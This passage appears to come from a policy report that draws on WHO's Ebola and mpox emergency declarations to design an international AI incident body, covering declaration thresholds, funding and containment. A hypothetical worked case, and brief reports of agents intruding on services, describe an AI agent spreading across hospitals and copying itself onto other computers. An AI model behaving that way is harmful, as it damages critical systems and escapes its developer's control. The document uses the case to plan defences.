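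The second period is harder to excuse. On 4 June a WHO scientist, Lucien Manga, told Sylvie Briand, who ran the epidemic diseases department in Geneva, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might hurt the countries concerned. On 10 June she and other officials warned the Director-General, Margaret Chan, in a memo that a declaration, or even a meeting of the Emergency Committee, "could be seen as a hostile act".

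The officials worried about trade as well as diplomacy. Guinea depends on exports of bauxite, an aluminium ore, and its health ministry was sharing figures only for confirmed cases. One of WHO's Ebola experts wrote that the ministry did this to reassure foreign mining staff, though a government spokesman denied that Guinea had hidden the scale of the outbreak. The officials also worried about the pilgrimage to Mecca that October.

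Many accounts also blame WHO's deference to its regional office for Africa, which has considerable autonomy. Harvey Fineberg told the National Academies workshop that the division of authority between headquarters and the regions weakened WHO's command of the response. This may well explain why help was slow to reach the field, but it does not explain the refusal to declare an emergency in June, because headquarters in Geneva was resisting a proposal that came from Africa.

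WHO was also short of staff and wary of criticism. *Toward a Common Secure Future*, a comparison of four reviews of the Ebola response, reports that WHO had earlier cut its emergency response unit by nearly two-thirds. In mid-2014 WHO was also dealing with polio and the respiratory disease MERS. The Stocking panel attributes the delay partly to the criticism WHO received for declaring an emergency over influenza in 2009.

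### WHO's defence

CTV News reported in March 2015 that WHO denied politics had influenced the decision and said people had misread the leaked documents. One of WHO's two substantive arguments was that people moved so freely between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone that the three countries formed a single outbreak area. On this view, the risk to the rest of the world appeared only in July, when an infected traveller flew from Liberia to Nigeria. The definition of a PHEIC gives this argument little support, since it refers to a risk to other states and makes no exception for neighbours with open borders.

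The other argument, that a declaration would harm the affected countries, was better. Briand compared such a declaration to signing a developing country's death warrant, and the travel bans that followed showed that this concern was justified. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's work on Ebola, said that WHO had hoped the declaration would bring staff and money, but it led people to restrict travel. Stocking said in *Global health response to crises needs reform* (2015), a news report in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, that such bans can also keep supplies and health workers out of the affected countries.

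But the declaration also brought help. The United States promised up to 3,000 troops and more than a dozen 100-bed hospitals, and Britain, France, China and Cuba sent or pledged staff and clinics. Other causes, including the case in Nigeria, may have contributed to this response. On balance, the evidence suggests WHO was right to expect harm from a declaration but gave too little weight to the harm from waiting.

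### What the reviewers wanted to change

The Stocking panel objected that the Director-General faced a "binary decision" between declaring a full emergency and declaring nothing. It recommended an intermediate level that would alert other countries sooner. David Fidler, a specialist in global health law, disagreed in *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015). He pointed out that the Director-General can convene the Emergency Committee without declaring anything. Chan had done so nine times over MERS, and each meeting produced guidance and kept attention on the disease.

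Fidler was right about the law. But the memo of 10 June described a committee meeting, like a declaration, as a possible hostile act, so the fear of offending governments prevented a meeting as well. An intermediate alert might have met the same resistance if it had required the same officials to offend the same governments.

*Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015) proposed transferring the power to declare emergencies from the Director-General to a standing emergency committee that would be open about its work and protected from political pressure. The paper was the report of a panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, of which Fidler was a member.

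States adopted neither idea. WHO referred the intermediate level to a review committee in 2015, and in the negotiations over the 2024 amendments states rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC. Instead, they added a new top level, the pandemic emergency. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) defines it as a more severe kind of PHEIC that also requires stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

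A higher alert level may help to mobilise governments in a catastrophe, but it does not prevent a late first alarm, which was the problem in 2014.

### The decisions since 2014

The table compares the Ebola decision of 2014 with four later ones.

| Event | Emergency Committee's advice | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | In favour | 8 August 2014 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | Against at three meetings, then in favour | 17 July 2019 |
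| Mpox, 2022 | Divided | July 2022, despite the division |
| Mpox, 2024 | In favour | 14 August 2024, a day after Africa CDC's |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), DRC and Uganda | In favour, two days after the declaration | 17 May 2026 |

The committee's reasons in 2018 and 2019 shifted from one meeting to the next. In April 2019 it saw "no added benefit" in declaring a PHEIC, although benefit is not part of the definition. By the June meeting the disease had killed about 1,400 people and spread to Uganda. The committee called the outbreak an emergency for the DRC and the region but found that it did not meet all three criteria for a PHEIC. It changed its advice after doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city with an international airport. The members were probably weighing the help a declaration would bring against the harm of travel bans. That is sensible, but they did it in closed meetings and under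 a legal test that did not clearly allow it, so outsiders could not check their reasoning.

A Director-General can declare an emergency without the committee's support. In 2022 the committee could not agree on whether mpox, a viral disease formerly called monkeypox, was an emergency, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway. Directors-General almost always follow the committee's advice, and no previous Director-General had departed from it.

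In May 2026 Tedros went further and declared before the committee had met, which no Director-General had done before (WHO (2026)). He acted 12 days after WHO's local office picked up the social media reports of 5 May. His statement, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), gives reasons under each part of the definition:

- **Extraordinary.** The clusters of deaths and the high share of positive samples pointed to a much larger outbreak than the one officials had counted, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed.
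- **A risk to other states.** Uganda had confirmed two cases in Kampala, with no apparent link between them, in travellers from the DRC.
- **A need for coordination.** Responders needed international help to find out how far the disease had spread and to contain it.

Tedros thus treated uncertainty about the size of the outbreak as a reason to declare an emergency, whereas WHO's leaders in 2014 had treated it as a reason to wait. The statement wrongly reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the capital, in a patient who then tested negative. WHO corrected the text, and the declaration stood because it did not depend on that patient.

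The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the decision. The formal recommendations followed on 22 May, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Governments did not have to wait for them to get advice, because the statement of 17 May already contained provisional advice. WHO rated the global risk as low at the time, which shows that an event can be an international emergency without threatening the whole world.

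The order of steps has some legal support, since Article 12 has the committee advise on temporary recommendations once the Director-General and the state agree. A strict lawyer could object that the same article lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider. The precedent is also limited in practice because both governments cooperated, and WHO thanked them for their frankness. No Director-General has yet declared an emergency in this way against a government's wishes.

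### A second body that can declare

In 2022, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, gained its own power to declare an outbreak a "public health emergency of continental security". It first used this power for mpox on 13 August 2024, and WHO declared a PHEIC the next day. The EU has had a similar power since 2022.

The power grew out of the slow response to Ebola in West Africa and the unequal supply of vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. African governments wanted a body that could declare an emergency without waiting for WHO. The close timing of the two declarations in 2024 suggests that having a second body with this power may prompt WHO to act sooner, although WHO's committee was already due to meet and might have given the same advice anyway.

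Africa CDC's statute does not define the emergency or list criteria for declaring one. The experts who advised on mpox had to write their own criteria, under nine headings that included severity, spread and public fear. Another group could choose different ones. Having two organisations declare emergencies also does not by itself bring more money or staff, and it may confuse governments if the declarations conflict. In 2024 Africa CDC and the World Health Organization avoided this confusion by issuing a joint response plan within weeks.

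### How sure to be before declaring

Whoever decides will have to do so on incomplete evidence. A short calculation shows how much certainty is enough. Let p be the probability that the event is a real emergency, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the loss that a declaration would avoid if the emergency is real. Declaring carries an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the alarm may be false. Not declaring carries an expected cost of pL. It is better to declare when

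pL > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C/(C + L)

If the avoidable loss is 20 times the harm from a false alarm, the threshold for declaring an emergency is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. A body that waits until the probability passes 50% is therefore acting as if a false alarm were as bad as a missed catastrophe.

The result depends on L, which depends on whether anyone acts on the declaration. If governments responded only with travel bans, L would be close to zero and almost no probability would be high enough to justify declaring. This is the reasonable central point of WHO's argument in 2014.

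In practice officials usually choose between declaring now and waiting for better information. Waiting costs only the extra harm that builds up in the meantime. Suppose that harm grows in step with the number affected, that it would come to H if responders acted now, and that the number doubles every T days. Waiting d days then adds H(2^(d/T) − 1). If the wait would settle the question completely, it is better to declare now when

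p > C/(C + H(2^(d/T) − 1))

The table gives this threshold for H = 20C. The first column of results uses the average doubling time of the West Africa epidemic, and the second uses the doubling time of the worked case.

| Length of wait | Doubling every 27 days | Doubling every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 79% | 21% |
| 2 days | 49% | 5% |
| 7 days | 20% | 0.5% |

For a disease like Ebola, waiting two days for the committee makes sense unless officials already put the chance of an emergency at about 50% or higher. For a fast intrusion, the same wait is a mistake if the chance is above 5%. Waiting would still be worthwhile in many cases if the committee could settle the question in 12 hours.

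The formula makes delay look better than it is, because it assumes that waiting removes all doubt. In 2014 each postponement may have seemed to do little harm on its own, but together they lasted long enough for the outbreak to double five times, and the figures remained unreliable throughout. If waiting is unlikely to produce new facts, the threshold should be lower than the table shows.

False alarms can raise the threshold for later declarations. If a body declared every event with a probability of exactly 1 in 21, it would be wrong 20 times for each time it was right. Governments would soon take less notice, and companies would complain more loudly. If each false alarm raised C by 20%, C would be about 2.5 times as high after five of them, and the threshold would rise from 5% to 11%. After ten, the threshold would be about 24%. Lost trust also lowers L, since fewer people act on the warning.

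These percentages are invented, but the effect is real. At the National Academies workshop, Fineberg recalled that critics thought WHO had acted too early over influenza in 2009, because the pandemic turned out milder overall than an average flu year. It killed unusually many younger people, so calling it a false alarm is debatable. Even so, the criticism made WHO more reluctant to act five years later.

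The first alarm should be a confidential warning to contact points, which an incident body can send on thin evidence because a false one does little harm. Declaring a public emergency is far more disruptive and should require stronger evidence.

### Six designs for an AI incident body

A single official can decide within hours, as Tedros did. The strongest objection is that Chan had the same power in 2014 and did not use it. An official who depends on governments for a budget and a second term may put off a decision that would offend them. With AI, there is also a danger of acting too soon, because a mistaken announcement could cost a company much of its market value before anyone had checked the facts.

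A **standing committee** of the kind Moon and colleagues proposed would be harder to pressure and could include technical specialists. But committees can be slow and timid, and the one for eastern Congo advised three times against declaring an emergency. Its members' independence would also be hard to secure. Critics of the 2009 declaration pointed to committee members' links with vaccine manufacturers, and many of the people who understand the most advanced AI systems work, or recently worked, for the companies that build them.

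**Automatic triggers.** States could agree in advance that an emergency exists once, say, three of them have confirmed the same intruder. Nobody would then have to take the blame for offending a government. But the third state would have a reason not to confirm its case. Guinea's practice of sharing only confirmed cases shows how easily a government can keep a count low. Attackers could also set off a trigger on purpose, and no list of triggers will cover every kind of incident.

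A graded system, with an alert level below the full emergency, would let officials warn early with little disruption. But they may settle for the lower level when they should declare the full emergency. WHO already graded emergencies internally in 2014. It placed the Ebola outbreak in the middle grade that spring and left it there until late July, which did little to mobilise anyone outside WHO.

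Letting regional bodies declare an emergency gives states another route if the central body stalls. Regional declarations suit diseases, which usually reach neighbouring countries first, but an AI intrusion spreads through shared software and may affect states on four continents. Each regional body would then see only part of the incident, and several might give the same developer conflicting advice.

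The United States and China might refuse to join a regime that could declare an emergency over their companies' systems without their consent, and most measures would need their cooperation to work. But giving a company's home state a veto would leave the decision to the government with the most to lose from a declaration, commercially and sometimes militarily. In 2014, anxiety about how governments would react helped delay the declaration of an Ebola emergency by two months. A formal veto would probably be worse, and the emergency health rules work without one.

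### A proposed procedure

No single design deals with both a reluctant official and a slow committee, so the proposal below combines several. The proposal is based on the health cases and on analogy, and its time limits are placeholders.

An AI emergency would have its own three-part test. The event must be extraordinary, it must put other states at risk of serious harm because the AI system, copies of it or the weakness it exploits could reach them, and it must be more than the developer or any one state can contain alone. The third condition is stricter than its counterpart in the IHR and excludes incidents that the developer can end by switching off its own system.

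1. The incident body's duty director can send a confidential alert to contact points at any hour, on a reasoned suspicion.
2. The director can declare an emergency after consulting the home state and the known affected states at the same time, for no more than four hours. None of them has a veto.
3. A standing committee reviews the declaration within 24 hours, and the declaration lapses unless a majority confirms it.
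4. The committee can also declare an emergency on its own initiative if the director does not.
5. The committee must meet within 12 hours if two states confirm the same intruder, if a developer reports that it cannot stop its system, or if a regional body or any affected state requests a meeting.
6. The director and the committee publish reasons under each part of the test, including when they decide against declaring. They state separately what good and harm they expect a declaration to do.

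The automatic triggers only call a committee meeting, so a state gains less by hiding a case and an attacker gains less by faking one. The committee's power to declare an emergency itself is meant to prevent a delay like the one over Ebola in June 2014. Members would serve fixed terms, disclose their financial interests and stand aside when an incident involves a company that has recently paid them. Enough of them would need to be on call to form a quorum at night.

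The weakest point is the four-hour consultation. A home state may need longer to find out what its developer knows, and it could withhold cooperation if it felt ignored. It would still have the right to present evidence at the committee's review the next day.

Few events should be declared emergencies. The Hugging Face intrusion had been over for a week when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, and the break-in at the Medicare portal was almost three months old when Australia heard of it. Neither would have met the third condition by then, but both would have justified an alert, since the OpenAI agents had used accounts on other services and the portal was still vulnerable.

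### The worked case from day 2 to day 5

On day 2 the agent has reached 20 organisations, and State B sends its notice, "cause unknown, possibly AI". The duty director might put the chance of a cross-border AI emergency at 10%. That is easily enough for an alert, since States C and D would spend only a few hours checking, but too low for a public declaration while nobody knows who runs the agent or whether its developer can stop it.

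On day 4, with 40 organisations affected, the developer in State A recognises the agent as its own. If the agent runs only on the developer's servers, the developer stops it and there is no emergency. The alert stays in force while the hospitals repair the software.

Suppose instead that the developer finds signs that the agent has copied itself to other people's computers, and the director estimates a 30% chance that copies are running. Above 21%, even a 12-hour wait would do more harm than good, so the director consults the states for four hours and then declares an emergency. If the estimate were 10%, it would be better to give the developer 12 hours to search and let the committee decide based on the results, but waiting two days would still be wrong.

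The next table shows how many organisations the agent would have reached by the time of the decision, counting from the developer's discovery on day 4.

| Procedure | Time to decision | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Director, after a four-hour consultation | 4 hours | About 42 |
| Standing committee | 12 hours | About 48 |
| Consultation of 48 hours, as Article 12 allows | 2 days | 80 |
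| The same consultation, then a two-day committee meeting as in August 2014 | 4 days | 160 |
| The interval between alert and declaration in May 2026 | 12 days | 2,560 |

State A might object that its developer has the problem under control and that a declaration would cause panic. The director would have to record the objection but could declare anyway. By the committee's review on day 5, the developer should have had time to examine the suspected copies. If they turned out to be inactive files, the committee would end the emergency and explain why. People would then trust the director's next estimate of 30% a little less.

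## Acting on a declaration: money, people and containment

WHO declared the 2026 Ebola emergency three days after notification, yet the outbreak became the largest in the history of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The same declaration covered Uganda, which had 20 cases and found no new ones after 16 July. What governments and aid agencies do after a declaration therefore matters at least as much as its timing. In an AI incident, much of that work would be switching off systems, most of which private companies control.

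### One declaration, two outcomes

The table shows confirmed cases and deaths in the DRC. The May figure comes from Cullinan's *Almost $3 Billion Raised For DRC's Ebola Outbreak* (2026) and the June figures from The Straits Times' *WHO announces $668 million six-month plan to fight Ebola* (2026). The rest come from WHO's August update, its November update (2026) and its latest update, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

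| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 8 | |
| 5 June | 381 | 62 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The steep rise in May and June partly reflects testing, since officials already knew of 246 suspected cases when only eight people had tested positive. Growth later slowed, and after 26 August the total took 98 days to slightly more than double. But the outbreak was still "out of control" in November, according to MSF's *Ebola in DRC*. In the three weeks before 17 November, 452 of the 720 deaths were outside treatment centres. Health workers followed up about 82% of patients' known contacts in late August and between 79% and 84% in the autumn, still well short of the 95% target.

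Uganda confirmed its first case on 15 May, the day after the patient died in a Kampala hospital. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) describes what the health ministry did next. The ministry told the hospital to quarantine everyone who might have had contact with the patient, and opened an isolation unit within six hours. Surveillance teams left for the border districts the same day, and mobile laboratories were running in two border towns within 24 hours. This was Uganda's ninth Ebola outbreak. The official in charge, Atek Kagirita, believed the first 72 hours mattered most. The government also closed the border with the DRC and postponed a religious festival that can attract two million people. Traders and the tourist industry lost business as a result.

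The comparison is not entirely fair to the DRC. Fifteen of Uganda's 20 patients brought the infection from the DRC, so Ugandan staff mostly had to stop individual imported cases from spreading, while Congolese staff faced an outbreak that had spread undetected for three months. Uganda's success shows that a practised health service can stop a small outbreak, but the DRC's outbreak was no longer small by 17 May.

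Other countries also contained the cases that reached them. Between 18 May and 28 August, WHO detected 76 possible Ebola events in 23 countries and territories, and investigators ruled out 70 of them. France had one case and no further spread. Kenya and Nigeria had no new cases in November and began the countdown to declaring their outbreaks over.

### Why the outbreak kept growing

Late detection explains much of the difficulty, because it made every later task larger. By late August, health workers had 26,850 contacts to follow up. No response could have recovered the lost months, however quickly WHO declared an emergency.

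WHO calls insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people in the two months before the declaration. UN Geneva (2026) reported Tedros's warning that insecurity, attacks on health facilities and population movements made it "nearly impossible" to trace contacts and isolate patients. But the size of this effect is uncertain. *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (Kapila, 2026) reviewed research on the 2018–2019 epidemic in the same region. One study found that conflict had significantly disrupted health work, while another found no significant short-term link between the number of conflict events and the spread of the disease. In Kapila's view, the evidence does not settle whether conflict caused most of the failure.

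More people died because there was no approved vaccine or treatment, but that can't explain the difference between the two countries, because Uganda had none either. *Harnessing Case Isolation and Ring Vaccination to Control Ebola* modelled the 2014 epidemic and suggests that a vaccine would have added little to isolation and contact tracing. It estimates that giving a preventive vaccine to people around each patient in Sierra Leone from the start of the main effort would have averted 36 additional cases. A vaccine that also worked after exposure would have averted 477, out of a total of more than 10,000.

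Aid cuts probably weakened the health service before the outbreak began. Development aid to Africa fell from about $26 billion in 2021 to $13 billion in 2025, according to Africa CDC figures reported by Giving Compass. Kapila finds underfunded health systems a more convincing explanation than conflict, but thinks the two together still do not explain the failure. He also faults WHO for not reacting more strongly when it learned that four health workers had died within four days. Nobody can fully separate these causes, because underfunding and conflict both make late detection more likely.

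### Pledges, payments and unpaid staff

Early in the outbreak, donors seemed to be backing out. The next table tracks the funding, using The Citizen's *Funding pledges for Ebola outbreak almost halved, Africa CDC says* (2026), Reuters' *Ebola response received less than 10% of pledges, Africa CDC says* (2026), ABC News' *Millions of dollars are unaccounted for in Ebola response, officials say* (2026), and figures from WHO, The Straits Times and Cullinan.

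| Date in 2026 | State of the funding |
|---|---|
| 20 May | WHO has approved $3.9 million from its contingency fund |
| 25 May | Donors have pledged almost $500 million |
| 28 May | Pledges are down to about $290 million after donors change their minds |
| 5 June | WHO and Africa CDC announce a six-month plan costing $518 million |
| 18 June | Pledges reach $910 million, but less than $90 million has arrived |
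| 24 September | The total raised passes $2.9 billion |
| Mid-October | Donors have paid out $962 million, and recipients have accounted for about $200 million |

The fall in pledges lasted less than a month, and by September the total was more than five times the cost of the June plan. Slow payment is a better explanation than shrinking pledges, although the money that had arrived by 18 June would have covered roughly the first month of the plan, at about $86 million a month ($518 million over six months). However, the plan had probably underestimated the outbreak, and early spending is worth more than later spending.

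Money also failed to reach the people doing the work. In early June, Congolese health workers were treating Ebola patients without pay (*Congo's health workers treat Ebola without pay as WHO seeks resources*, Associated Press, 2026), and staff later went on strike over unpaid salaries and dangerous conditions. By mid-July, WHO had received about 40% of the $115 million it had appealed for (*WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola*, Reuters, 2026). In October the Congolese government, which had received no donor money directly, cut the number of accredited aid organisations from almost 100 to 25 while it investigated where the funds had gone. Many organisations had not reported their spending, but that does not prove that anyone stole the money.

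Trained staff were also scarce, and money can't supply them within a few weeks. In September MSF was running more than 400 beds, a third of the response's total, and appealed urgently for health workers with Ebola training (MSF, 2026).

### The late surge of 2014

Funding followed a similar course in West Africa. Grépin, a health policy researcher who studied the donations, writes that the declaration of 8 August started the international response. Donors had pledged almost $3 billion by the end of December, about twice what the official appeals asked for, according to the Center for Global Development. But they had paid out only about a third of that, Park reported when the study appeared in February 2015.

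The UN set up its Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, with headquarters in Ghana, six weeks after the declaration. Its first target was to isolate 70% of patients and bury 70% of the dead safely within 60 days. In the ring vaccination model, large-scale control work starts on 5 September in Liberia, four weeks after the declaration, and on 8 October in Sierra Leone, almost nine weeks after it. By those dates, the work in Liberia began before the mission existed, so the mission can't have started it.

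In *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, Kucharski and colleagues (2015) estimated that the treatment beds added by responders averted about 56,600 cases by early February 2015, including cases that would have gone unreported. They fitted a transmission model to the epidemic in 12 districts, then ran it again without the added beds. They estimated that opening the same beds one month earlier would have averted another 12,500 cases.

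Such estimates are accurate only if they attribute the right share of the decline to beds. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* points out that the new beds coincided with safer funerals and efforts to win people's cooperation. The figure for a one-month delay is the more useful of the two because it compares two realistic responses.

*Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* models the epidemic in Liberia from 23 September to 31 October 2014. It estimates that there would have been 2,244 more cases without specialised treatment units, 4,487 more without community care centres or similar places of lower risk, and 9,097 more without either. The simpler facilities averted more cases than the treatment units, and the two together averted more than the sum of their separate effects. An AI response might likewise gain more from basic measures that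 many organisations can take than from a few expert teams.

### Emergency funds and insurance that did not pay

WHO can draw on its contingency fund, set up after the West Africa epidemic, before donors answer an appeal. The fund worked as intended in May 2026, and Tedros had approved $3.9 million within three days of the declaration. That was less than 1% of the cost of the six-month plan, enough for the first teams and supplies but not for a long response.

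The World Bank tried to raise larger sums in advance with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. Part of the facility was cash that officials could release at their discretion. The rest was insurance, partly in the form of bonds. Investors earned interest on the bonds and would lose some of their capital if an epidemic met conditions written into the contract. Insurers call such conditions a parametric trigger, because the payment depends on measured facts such as the number of deaths rather than an assessment of the actual loss.

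Ebola cover totalled $150 million, with $95 million in bonds and $55 million in insurance, according to Strohecker. Michael Bennett, a World Bank official, said in the same report that payment required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country. The contract required at least 20 deaths in a second country. By late August 2019, the epidemic in the eastern DRC had caused almost 1,700 confirmed deaths, far more than the total required, but the insurance paid nothing because the disease had not spread enough across the border (Artemis, a trade publication on insurance investment). The disease had reached Uganda in June, but Uganda contained it.

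The cash part did pay out. The Bank approved $20 million in February 2019 and $30 million that August, and the facility could transfer money within days of approval (World Bank, 2019). *The devil’s in the detail* reports that the insurance paid out only once, when the Bank allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries for COVID-19 on 27 April 2020. WHO had declared COVID-19 an emergency almost three months earlier.

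The second-country rule existed because the insurance was meant for epidemics that affected several countries, and a broader trigger would have made it more expensive. Investors also wanted conditions that nobody could manipulate. But the rule withheld money while the disease was still mostly in one country, when spending could do most to protect its neighbours.

### When an AI fund should pay

The same rule would fail in the worked case. On day 4, all 40 affected organisations may be in State B, while hospitals in States C and D run the same software but have detected no intruder. A fund that waited for victims in a second state would pay nothing while the hospitals in C and D still had time to protect themselves.

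An AI emergency fund should therefore hold cash in advance and release a first payment when the incident body declares an emergency. The duty director could also release a small sum after a confidential alert, because checking other countries' systems costs little. Neither payment would require a minimum number of victims or affected states. Automatic payment gives poor states a reason to seek a declaration, but the amounts can be modest and go directly to the technical teams.

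Later payments would need a budget and public accounts showing who received what. The dispute over Ebola money in October shows why the fund should agree on the format of these accounts before an emergency, because chasing almost 100 organisations for records takes officials away from the response. Insurance could still help with very large losses, as long as responders do not depend on it in the first weeks.

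### What an AI declaration would set in motion

A declaration should come with recommended measures, and the table lists five. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Measure | Who can take it today | Likely speed | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a model or service | The developer, sometimes on a regulator's order | Minutes on the developer's own servers, days or weeks by order | Every product that relies on the model |
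| Revoke credentials | The organisation that issued them | Minutes, once it knows which ones | Automated jobs and staff access |
| Patch software | The supplier writes the patch and each user installs it | Hours or days to write, often weeks to reach everyone | Systems that don't work with the patch |
| Isolate computers | Their owner or the cloud provider, sometimes on a court's order | Minutes to hours if the provider cooperates | Other programs on the same machines, and evidence |
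| Send technical teams | A state or company, with the host state's consent | Hours for remote help, days in person | The experts' usual work |

The developer can suspend a model far faster than anyone else. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the AI Act, but a formal order needs evidence and reasons. An affected state outside the EU can usually only block a service on its own territory, which does not stop an agent abroad from attacking its computers. Suspension also has no effect on copies that run elsewhere.

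Shutting down a widely used model could take away a tool that hospitals and banks need during the emergency. The first recommendation should usually be to stop the agent involved and others with the same access, and to suspend the whole model only if the fault is likely to recur. Patient safety may limit either step.

**Revoking credentials.** Stolen passwords and access keys let an intruder return even after somebody closes the original security hole. Hugging Face replaced two stolen credentials before it knew whose agents had taken them, so responders can take this step before investigators identify the developer. But OpenAI's agents had also used accounts on four other services, and only the owners of those services could close the accounts. The incident body could help by sending each owner a list of suspect accounts. Revoking every credential at a hospital at once would also lock out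 doctors, so staff need a tested way to restore access.

**Patching.** A patch does nothing until users install it. Microsoft published a patch for the flaw used in the 2017 WannaCry attack two months beforehand, but the attack still disrupted hospitals in Britain. Rushing out an update is also risky. CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update in July 2024 after 78 minutes, but repairs took days because staff had to fix many of the crashed machines by hand. Hospitals can often disconnect the vulnerable software from the internet first and install the patch after somebody has tested it.

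**Isolating computers.** If an agent has copied itself to rented machines, the cloud provider can disconnect them, and providers' contracts usually allow this when a customer's machine attacks others. The provider should first save the machines' memory as evidence. A government that wants to act on a machine in another country may have to go through that country's courts, which can take months. Responders may be unable to disconnect copies on home computers or in a country that refuses to help. They can then only block the agent's traffic and fix the security flaws it uses.

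**Sending technical teams.** The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025 provides for a reserve of private security companies that member states can call on in a major attack. This is one possible model for helping states without their own specialists. A global reserve would need similar contracts in advance, including rules on pay, liability and access to confidential data. The developer's engineers would know the agent best and should help, but somebody independent should lead, because the developer may later have to answer for the damage.

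The incident body could recommend these measures but not order them, just as WHO's temporary recommendations are only advice. Each state joining the regime should therefore name an official who can order the first four measures within a few hours, and should change its laws if no official has that power. States can also settle consent to foreign teams beforehand. These proposals are based on analogies with health and cyber security, and nobody has tried them in an AI emergency.

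### National plans and exercises

Several governments have begun to prepare. China has graded cyber incidents into four levels since 2017, and its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, names AI safety among the risks for which officials must prepare. A graded plan could save hours by settling in advance which level of government takes charge. But China's plan is domestic and creates no duty to warn or assist other states.

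In 2024, the US cyber security agency CISA held two tabletop exercises with companies, in which participants talked through invented AI incidents without touching real systems. CISA then published a voluntary playbook for companies on sharing information. We can learn little from either the Chinese plan or the American exercises about how officials would perform in a real emergency across borders.

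Uganda had gained practice from eight real outbreaks. AI responders have had few comparable emergencies, so they have to practise through exercises. Discussing a scenario can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, but it can't show whether a cloud provider will answer the telephone on a Sunday night. A more demanding exercise would ask a developer to stop a harmless test agent, a provider to isolate a test machine and a hospital to work for an hour without one of its systems, with organisers timing each step. States could run this exercise together once a year and publish the times, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

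Rival governments could take part in joint exercises without revealing much about their models, since the exercises would test contact points and shutdown procedures. A government might still hesitate to show how slowly it reacts, so the first exercises could publish only average response times.

### The worked case after the declaration

On day 4 the developer in State A stops its own agent but finds signs that copies are running elsewhere. The duty director declares an emergency four hours later, when 42 organisations are affected. The final number of victims then depends on how long it takes to stop the spread.

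| Time from declaration until spread stops | Organisations affected |
|---|---|
| 1 day | About 60 |
| 3 days | About 120 |
| 7 days | About 480 |

Stopping the spread completely may be impossible if some copies stay hidden. Responders can still make the number of infected organisations fall by cleaning them up faster than the agent reaches new ones. With doubling every two days, the intrusion grows at a rate of about 0.35 per day. If patching or disconnection protects a share *v* of the remaining targets, *N* organisations are infected, and one team cleans *c* organisations a day, the number of teams *k* must satisfy

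k > 0.35 × (1 − v) × N/c

Suppose a team of four people needs two days per organisation, so *c* is 0.5. With no targets protected and 42 organisations infected, responders need 30 teams to keep up with new infections. If they first protect 90% of the targets, 60 organisations are infected a day later, but five teams are enough to keep up. Five teams would make very slow progress, while fifteen would clear all 60 organisations in a little over nine days.

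The next table is an illustrative plan for the first three days. All times and staff numbers are invented, and the plan assumes that State D has no response team of its own.

| Hours after declaration | Action | Who acts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Send the agent's traces and the recommended measures to all contact points | Incident body | 6 |
| 0–4 | Revoke the credentials found in the agent's records | Developer and the services concerned | 10 |
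| 2–6 | Disconnect the vulnerable software where patient care allows | Hospitals in B, C and D | 2 per hospital |
| 2–12 | Save the memory of machines running copies, then isolate them | Cloud providers | 15 |
| 6–24 | Test and release a patch | Software supplier in B | 20 |
| From 24 | Clean infected systems in B and C | Ten national teams | 40 |
| From 24 | Help State D remotely, then on site by hour 72 | Five foreign teams | 20 |

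At $2,000 per person per day, the 15 clean-up teams would cost $1.2 million for ten days. A fund of $3.9 million, the amount WHO had approved for Ebola by 20 May 2026, could cover that and leave money for hospitals that had to work on paper. If the same measures took effect only on the third day after the declaration, with 120 organisations infected, responders would need twice as many teams, at twice the cost, to clear them in the same time.

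The plan's weakest point is disconnecting hospital software in the first six hours. Some hospitals will decide that they cannot safely work without the software, and if that leaves half the targets exposed, the minimum number of teams needed on the second day rises from five to 21. State D could also lose days deciding whether foreign specialists may see patient data, unless it has agreed the terms before the incident.

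## Sharing evidence across borders during an emergency

Responders need evidence of what an intruder did before they can stop it and repair the damage, and after a cross-border incident some of that evidence is in another country. Ebola researchers had a similar problem in 2014, when laboratories around the world held virus samples but published little of what they learned from them. Governments have since tried to trade access to such material for a share of the resulting vaccines and treatments, but as of December 2026 they are still arguing over the terms.

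### The Ebola genomes

A virus picks up small mutations as it spreads, so comparing its genome, or full genetic sequence, in different patients can show who probably infected whom. In April 2014 an international group published three Ebola genomes from Guinea. Two months later a team at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts sequenced 99 more and immediately uploaded them to GenBank, a public database. *Genomic surveillance elucidates Ebola virus origin and transmission during the 2014 outbreak* (Gire, Goba and colleagues, 2014) reports that these 99 genomes came from 78 patients in Sierra Leone.

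The genomes confirmed that the virus had spread from Guinea to Sierra Leone and was passing between people, with no sign of new infections from bats or other animals. Health workers could therefore concentrate on patients' human contacts. The genomes also differed from the sequences that five existing laboratory tests were designed to detect, so those tests might become less reliable.

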